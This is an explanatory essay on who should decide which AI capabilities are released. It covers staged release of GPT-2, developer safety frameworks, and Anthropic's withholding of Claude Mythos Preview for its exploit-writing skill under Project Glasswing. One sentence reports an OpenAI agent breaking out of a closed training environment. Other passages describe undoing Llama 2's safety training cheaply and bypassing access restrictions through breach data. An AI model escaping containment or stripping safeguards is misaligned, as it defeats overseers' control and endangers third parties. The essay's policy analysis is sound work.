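# Who should decide which AI capabilities are released: the case for developers and vetted experts, and the case against

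## What is decided when an AI model is released

An AI model is a computer program that gains its abilities through training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts text or carries out tasks well. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can afford to train the most capable models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When training ends, the company has a file of weights that nobody outside it can use. The next step is a release decision, which is a choice about whether, when, in what form and to whom to give the model, one of its capabilities, or a finding that someone has made with it.

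The choice is hard because much of what makes a model useful also makes it dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to break in. Finding exploitable flaws is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could severely harm third parties if people misused it. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no standards body for responsible release and wrote that developers largely decided the matter themselves. She granted that developers probably understand their own systems best, but doubted that any one organisation often has the range of expertise needed to foresee a system's wider effects.

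### Several decisions under one word

A developer may keep a model to itself, as DeepMind did when it announced its language model Gopher without giving outsiders access. If it does release the model, it has to pick a date, and it may hold a finished model for months while it runs tests or while likely victims of misuse prepare. In a staged release, the developer gives access to more people or releases stronger versions in steps, and watches the effects as it goes.

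It also has to choose safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as classifiers that screen what users ask. Choosing them requires someone to decide what counts as unsafe. Solaiman cites research on the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter mostly blocked sexually explicit pictures and let violence and gore through.

Releasing a model also means deciding who can use it. A model can go to everyone, to paying customers or to a short list of users, and different users can get different versions. Under trusted access, vetted users receive capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The form of access is a separate choice. The developer can run the model on its own servers and let people send requests to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

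Releasing a model's findings is a separate decision from releasing the model. If a model discovers a security flaw in widely used software, its developer can publish the details, tell only the people who maintain the software, or tell no one. Published details could do damage even if the model stays unreleased.

Public debate tends to reduce decisions about release to open versus closed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that the usual framing conflates how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability. A company could choose to build a very capable system but restrict who can use its capabilities.

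### From closed to open

Solaiman sorts releases into six levels and gives the examples below. The last column, on what a developer can undo, follows from who holds the weights.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) | It can open the model later |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | It can cancel later stages; downloaded versions stay out |
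| Hosted | Use through a simple interface on the developer's servers | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as training data | OPT-175B (Meta) | No |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |

The scale combines more than one kind of choice. Staged release describes timing, and each stage can use any of the other forms of release. GPT-2's stages, for example, were downloads. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who may use a system, as an additional choice that applies to hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating a download works poorly because recipients can pass on the weights without the developer seeing it. Stable Diffusion's makers began with a hosted version and planned to publish the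 weights later, but the weights leaked within 12 days.

Her framework does not identify which level of openness is best. Openness lets outsiders audit a system and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies, while restricting access makes misuse easier to control. Most of the later debate about who should decide starts from this trade-off.

For the middle of the scale, Toby Shevlane's paper *Structured access* (2022) proposes that developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of a model instead of handing it over. The developer must restrict what people may do with the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, uses GPT-3 as an example. OpenAI kept the weights, let researchers and companies send requests, banned certain uses such as targeted political advertising, and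 could watch for violations and cut off those responsible. Shevlane ties this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain they are already irreversible. A developer that hosts its model can learn of serious harm and still narrow or withdraw access. He also notes that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggests that a neutral third party might do so instead.

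Developers have no such second chance when they release a model's weights. Toh and Jain note that the host of a model can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down after release. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy, and users may also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the versions that people make from it.

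Hosting a model does not make its release fully reversible. The developer can cut off a user but cannot take back working attack code the user already has, and nobody can unpublish a finding. Even withholding a model, which seems the most reversible choice because the developer can release it later, has effects that cannot be undone. People miss the benefits they would have had in the meantime, and a rival may publish something equivalent.

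### GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It came in four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

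OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use the model to generate misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release", which became attached to the episode, does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

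In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months and did not announce a schedule of stages. MIT Technology Review recounted that summer that OpenAI had switched to staged release in May. That month, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and gave selected partners the two larger ones. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

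OpenAI's partners supplied much of the evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked some of the better samples. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its November announcement. It also pointed out that readers gave the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. That argument tends to favour further releases, since each one makes the next look like a small step. OpenAI published a detector for GPT-2's text at the same time, and admitted that this would help adversaries evade detection.

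The criticism had started at once. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar wrote, "What you are doing is opposite of open," in a post that Packt Hub collected. She accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of thwarting reproducibility, on which science depends. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that weighing the misuse of released models was the only sustainable path for the field.

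A more practical objection came from Brown University, where two master's students with no experience in language modelling rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They published their weights in August, before OpenAI published its own, reasoning that many others could also rebuild the model and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, changed his mind about publishing his version after talking to other researchers.

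People drew different lessons from GPT-2's nine-month staged release. OpenAI's team (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months had allowed risk analysis and given others time to adapt, and that the method was worth developing. They conceded that their monitoring of public forums could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent.

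Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, became one of the episode's sharper critics. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the misuses his team predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems, and that they had so far mattered less than the team expected. He suspected that holding GPT-2 back had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that training such a model had become more than a hundred times cheaper in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls that fast. His argument is stronger against permanent control than against a delay of some months, if somebody uses that time well.

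Little harm was recorded in 2019, but this does not settle whether the caution was justified, because the cause could have been either a model too weak to do much harm or a well-managed release. Clark's account supports the first explanation.

Solaiman found that limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. According to The Decoder, gradual release never caught on, and developers instead tested a model, added safeguards and then released it. Both accounts can be true because companies kept the weights private and sold the public access to the models.

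### The developer's own rules

Frontier developers now make many of these decisions under frameworks they wrote themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These work in much the same way. The firm defines capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous in areas such as biology or computer intrusion, and tests its models for those abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires stronger security against theft of the weights and stronger safeguards on use. The firm chooses the thresholds, designs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the safeguards suffice. Toh and Jain regard this arrangement as fast but lacking independent verification. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the frameworks were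 voluntary and uneven in mid-2025, and that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework. The paper added that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous for open release.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, announced the same day. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 with restricted access. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, but it lifted the restriction on 30 June. Anthropic released new versions of both models in September and again in November.

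## The case for letting developers and vetted experts decide

Anthropic itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview and chose which organisations received it. Someone who thinks the company was right, and that developers should keep making such decisions, can argue as follows.

1. Wide release of some capabilities would cause severe harm, and holding them back prevents that harm.
2. The people who built and tested a model, with the specialists they consult, know its dangers best.
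3. They can tell users who would handle the capability safely from users who would not.
4. They will put public safety ahead of their own gain.
5. Whoever is best placed to judge a danger should decide what to do about it.

If all five premises hold, developers and the experts they consult should decide which capabilities to release, and to whom. The first four are factual claims, and they show at most that developers would decide well. Only the fifth supports the claim that they should be the ones to decide. Different people have defended different parts of the argument, and few would accept all of it.

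### Harm, and time to prepare

In its April announcement, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic predicted that skills like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the fallout "could be severe". The company did not expect to prevent that spread permanently. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving defenders "a head start" to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. This limited aim makes the premise easier to defend, because Jack Clark's argument from falling costs has less force against a delay than against a permanent restriction.

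Anthropic's evidence came from a test on the web browser Firefox. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks, or exploits, only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Firefox's makers had already repaired all of these flaws in the next version.

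The programmer Simon Willison reproduced those figures on the day of the announcement and defended the decision. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He believed the warning anyway, partly because people outside Anthropic had noticed the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from worthless to real. Willison also traced one of the flaws Anthropic described in the OpenBSD operating system to a public fix for code about 27 years old. He concluded that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". His checks support the claim that the capability exists but don't show how much harm the delay prevents.

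### Knowledge of the model

Anthropic's own testers were the first to see what Mythos could do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and presented Project Glasswing as the company's response. A month later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and also join those blocks into a complete attack. The paper gave this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Before any release, outsiders can learn such things only if the developer tells them or gives them access.

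Anthropic has come close to saying that developers understand their systems best, though this doesn't follow from their knowing about them first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states an aim "to close the gap between what evaluators understand" about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. The company is the one that understands more. The premise is strongest when it combines this inside knowledge with that of specialists who understand the harm. Anthropic works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

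Developers also control most of the means of making a model safer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" and on how they test them. He was arguing that risk depends on choices rather than fate, and he did not claim in that sentence that developers have a right to make those choices alone.

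### Safe users and unsafe ones

A developer that can tell defenders from attackers can give a dangerous capability only to defenders. Otherwise it must release the capability to everyone or to no one, and withholding it from everyone would also deny it to the people who repair software. Anthropic based Project Glasswing on the assumption that developers can make this distinction. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them for the work they do, since an organisation that maintains a widely used program has an obvious reason to fix the flaws a model finds in it.

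In June Anthropic began screening requests as well as selecting users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public model, Fable 5, had safeguards to stop everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure or to ask about sensitive biology. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted. In April, when the company trusted its choice of partners but did not yet trust its filters, it said that general release of such a model would require safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". If such filters work well, developers have less need to know who each user is.

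According to Sherwood News, OpenAI similarly let partners assess an advanced cybersecurity tool before a wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that responding to new risks will take cooperation with competitors and governments.

### Safety before gain

Developers who ask to be trusted with release decisions usually cite what they have given up for caution. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claims that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. (Only two months separate the April announcement from the public release of Fable 5, so he presumably counted from before the announcement.) OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September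 after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Defenders of this view do not have to believe that the people in charge are unusually selfless. Amodei argues that the market can reward caution, a process he calls a "race to the top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He wrote that, almost without fail, those companies took more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He also calls the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, very real, and claims only that the good incentive can counteract it.

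In 2017, Altman gave a different reason to trust OpenAI, saying it was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the remark to argue for nonprofit control. Altman's assurance relied on the company's legal form, so it holds only as far as that form binds the people who decide.

### From judging well to deciding

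A developer who asserts the fifth premise is much harder to find. Anthropic wrote in its Glasswing announcement that "No single organization can do this alone" and that governments had an essential role. It did not claim that its knowledge gave it authority. Willison accepted the outcome in April ("I can live with that") without saying that Anthropic had a right to settle the matter.

Firms may ordinarily decline to sell what they have made, so Anthropic did not need the premise about expertise to withhold Mythos. But ownership would equally entitle a careless firm to release a dangerous model. Defenders of a company's right to decide need the premise to explain why a government should not overrule the company, or why a security researcher who was refused access should accept the refusal as more than a business decision.

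### The argument from speed

Someone who rejects that premise may still accept that developers have to decide for now. Models change faster than laws. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with three newer versions within eight months. Once a model is finished, someone has to decide whether to release it, since withholding it is also a decision. The company will make that decision if no public body has the power and staff to do so.

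Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* took Mythos as a sign of how fast dangerous capabilities are arriving and how hard it is to reduce their risks before they spread. In its report on testing the model, quoted in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic said it found it "alarming" that the world seemed set to build superhuman systems quickly without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Neither concluded that developers should therefore keep the decision, and Anthropic was asking others to act.

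The argument from speed supports letting developers decide only until a public body can take over. Until then, a developer should prefer choices that the public body could later reverse, and publishing a model's weights can't be reversed. The argument therefore supports withholding a capability much more strongly than releasing it this way.

In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for oversight in September. This confirms that legislation is slow, but it also shows how easily an interim arrangement could become permanent. The US government did, however, restrict Anthropic's June models three days after their release, which suggests that the executive can act quickly even if a legislature cannot.

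### Three versions of the proposal

"Let the experts decide" can mean at least three arrangements. Experts may advise a public body, which then decides. They may decide themselves, under rules that a public body sets and can enforce. Or developers may decide at their own discretion, consulting whomever they like. Each arrangement requires a different amount of the case for developers and experts to be true.

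| Premise | Experts advise a public body | Experts decide within public rules | Developers decide at their own discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back prevents severe harm | Needed for any advice to withhold | Needed wherever the rules allow withholding | Needed |
| Builders and their specialists know best | They need only know something the body does not | Needed for judging particular cases | Needed in full |
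| Safe users can be told from unsafe ones | Needed only if the body wants trusted access | Needed only if the rules provide for trusted access | Needed for trusted access |
| Deciders put public safety first | Honest advice is enough | Needed in part, since audits and penalties can make up for weak motives | Needed in full |
| The best judge should decide | Not needed | Needed only for applying the rules | Needed in full |

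A person could therefore think Anthropic is the best judge of Mythos and still want a public agency to make the final decision. Evidence that companies put profit first would greatly weaken the case for letting them decide, but only slightly weaken the case for asking their engineers to testify.

Some arrangements fall between developer control and public control. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. They noted that legislators increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account and build them into reporting requirements. A company that must report on its framework no longer has complete discretion, but the public has not set the rules,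 because the company wrote the framework.

### Doctors, aircraft engineers and nuclear regulators

People defer to experts over many dangers, and a defender of developers can reasonably ask why AI should be different. The closest parallel to trusted access is medicine, where a doctor writing a prescription decides, case by case, who may have a drug too dangerous to sell freely. But doctors generally prescribe medicines that a public agency has already approved, and they do not usually own the company that makes them. The patient, who bears most of the risk, can also refuse the treatment, whereas people whose hospital or bank is attacked by someone using an AI model never had that choice. For most treatments, the doctor advises and the patient decides, which is closer to having experts advise a public body than to having them make the decision.

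Aircraft engineers resemble AI developers more, because they judge machines that their own employers built. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, because they know the designs and the agency could not staff the whole task. This is good support for the premise about knowledge. However, the engineers work to the agency's standards, and the agency can ground an aircraft, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved, which shows that experts' motives still need checking, however much they know. Aviation also has the advantage of decades of accident records, whereas the first model that Anthropic withheld for its hacking skills dates from April 2026.

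Experts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide whether a nuclear reactor may operate, using technical knowledge that few voters have. But the commission's members are public officials, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a plant's owner cannot license itself. The comparison with AI therefore favours expert decisions under public rules and counts against leaving the decision to developers. It is weakest on who has the technical knowledge, because the US government ran the country's early nuclear programme and had its own specialists from the start, while companies built the frontier AI models.

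In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites banks, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. These outside specialists would have the same kind of access as employees and would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The comparison holds for access and continuous observation. But a bank supervisor represents a state that can give the bank orders, while METR has come into Anthropic at the company's invitation to assess risks and publish its findings.

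### Developers against their own discretion

That September essay also contains an admission that weakens the case for trusting developers. Anthropic's reports on its models' abilities and risks run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The technical writer Brittney Ball highlighted that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), and argued that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even when nobody lies, because an employee decides where the account stops.

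The admission is consistent with the premise that developers know most, but it means that outsiders who rely on the company's reports cannot check what the company knows or whether it has acted on that knowledge. Amodei's remedy was to let evaluators in under a contract that, by Ball's account, lets them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Ball objected that much of what the evaluators learn might still never reach ordinary users.

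Amodei also questioned the arrangement as a whole. In a September interview quoted by Rupar (2026), he said it had always been "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company", and that government and the public needed a stake. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that he favoured joint governance over sole government control. VandeHei and Allen report that he went further in November, suggesting that the government be given authority to block training or releases as part of a wider set of legislative proposals.

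Amodei came closest to attacking the fifth premise in his reply to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI might one day take over some human decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He was rejecting rule by machines, but it is hard to see why superior competence should entitle a company to govern if it does not entitle an AI system to do so.

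OpenAI moved in a similar direction on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. According to Constantin, they want AI companies to agree on the limits together and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that society should decide how far such systems should exceed human intelligence. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

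The memo is mainly about how capable AI should become, not who should receive a capability that already exists. In it, OpenAI does not ask for a public body to decide on each release. It rejects letting each developer set its own limits, partly because a cautious company would fall behind the others. OpenAI is therefore worried that a company may lose out to competitors by acting on good judgement, and is not admitting that its engineers are bad judges of danger. This worry bears on the premise about motives.

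VandeHei and Allen read the statements more broadly, as companies saying that "they don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, denies that the statements go against the speakers' interests, which would be a reason to give them extra weight. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, with fixed costs that large companies can absorb and startups cannot. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, neither company now defends unlimited discretion for developers.

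Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

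## Whether holding a capability back prevents harm

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview to gain time, which prevents harm only if defenders use it to repair software before attackers get an equally capable tool. The case is the fullest test so far of whether holding a capability back prevents harm. Anthropic has published figures on what the model could do and on how many of the software flaws it found have been fixed, and outsiders have checked some figures of each kind.

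### What the model could do

Besides the Firefox test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes it caused on a five-step scale, with the fifth step meaning complete control of the program. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate programs, all fully up to date. A thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

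The engineers' experience is the most relevant evidence on whether holding the model back prevents harm. Skilled attackers could already write exploits, but a model that writes them for anyone who asks would let unskilled people attack too. Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits. The ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, so other developers should expect it too as their models get better at programming.

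As Anthropic acknowledged, almost every successful run behind the Firefox figure relied on the same two flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Mythos Preview independently. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a later version of the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside them. Drawing on AISI's first round of tests, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

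The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests into one index in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also just paid for a lot of extra searching. The model found one real but minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

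The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch's review is consistent with his claim. But it doesn't support the broader suspicion that the model was nothing new, since tests run by others show an advance in building exploits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld the model because it thought attackers could benefit before defenders did. Carlini and colleagues compared the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now depend on them. The team expected AI models to favour defenders in the long run too, but wrote that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release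 these models".

Project Glasswing was meant to help defenders during that period. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage credits for the launch partners and the other organisations it had admitted. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups: $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could use the credits to look for flaws and write repairs, but someone still has to check and publish each repair, and in open-source software that person is often a volunteer.

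In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Each new member adds more defenders and one more place from which an intruder could steal access.

### The head start

The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent. Its value depends on how fast people can fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws on the first day and programmers patch 60 a week. With a ten-week head start, they patch 600 and leave 400 open. If attackers caught up after only four weeks, 760 would still be open. Patching all 1,000 would take nearly 17 weeks.

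In practice, programmers can repair the worst flaws first, so the remaining 400 may be mostly minor. But an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw to get into a given system, and the model keeps finding new flaws while people repair the old ones.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. If they take two weeks, they have closed only 480 of the 1,000 flaws after ten weeks. The 120 patches that are released but not yet installed may help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows without the source code, and the model turned 8 of them into complete attacks. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits from patches when the company switched off their safeguards, but they built fewer.

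### Flaws found, reported and patched

On 22 May Anthropic reported that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them in their own software. The company did not give the total number repaired, but some examples are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives other AI models part of the credit for its security work. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

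Findings in open-source software are easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there and what happens to each one. The count covers all Claude models, so it overstates what Mythos Preview did alone. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked the count against Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. His *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* covers the first weeks, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) returns to the ledger after almost five months.

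| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to the software's maintainers | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 75 of the 530 serious ones reported |
| Late August 2026 | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 by Anthropic's count, 202 in the ledger |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Between the August and November counts, Anthropic's total of patched flaws rose by 208, or about 21 a week. At that pace, the people who maintain these programs would need about four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and because it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not be real. Still, the backlog is so large that even a year's head start would have left most of the reported flaws open.

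By May, Anthropic had recognized that finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm them, report them and write the patches. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Garrity calculated in June that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the flaws it had already found. He pointed out that other people's AI tools would find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and worried about how many of those flaws attackers would exploit before they were fixed.

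He also doubted that the flaws were as serious as Anthropic's early announcements suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity could not reconcile Anthropic's 421 patches with the 202 in its ledger. For November, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports, after finding many duplicates. The corrections make the record more trustworthy, but they give some support to Schneier's complaint in June that outsiders were being asked to take the data on trust.

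Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic said the repairs were faster because these firms were fixing software they controlled, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. So a few weeks of early access can greatly help a large company with its own engineers, but a volunteer project may get little from it unless someone also pays for the repairs.

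### What shortened the head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's lead began to shrink almost immediately.

Bloomberg reported in April that a few users of a private Discord channel had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* mentioned the report while covering Mozilla's repairs. The first public success of the restricted release and the first known failure of the restriction came in the same month. Access by a few intruders is very different from a public release, but defenders lose their head start over each attacker once that attacker gains access,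 which took these users less than a day.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. Both comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version Glasswing partners received did clearly better. Epoch put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic therefore had a lead, but it was probably closer to the bottom of Anthropic's estimate than to the top.

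A rival's model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can use it. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a more permissive version only to vetted defenders. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 with safeguards, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. From then on, the head start depended more on how well the safeguards worked than on which company had the capability.

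Models with open weights are a bigger threat to the head start, because users can remove their safeguards. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, argued in April that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had advertised. He tested eight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. He isolated the function containing the flaw, described how the function worked, and asked the models to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including an open model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a few characters of text). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of eight models worked out the whole problem.

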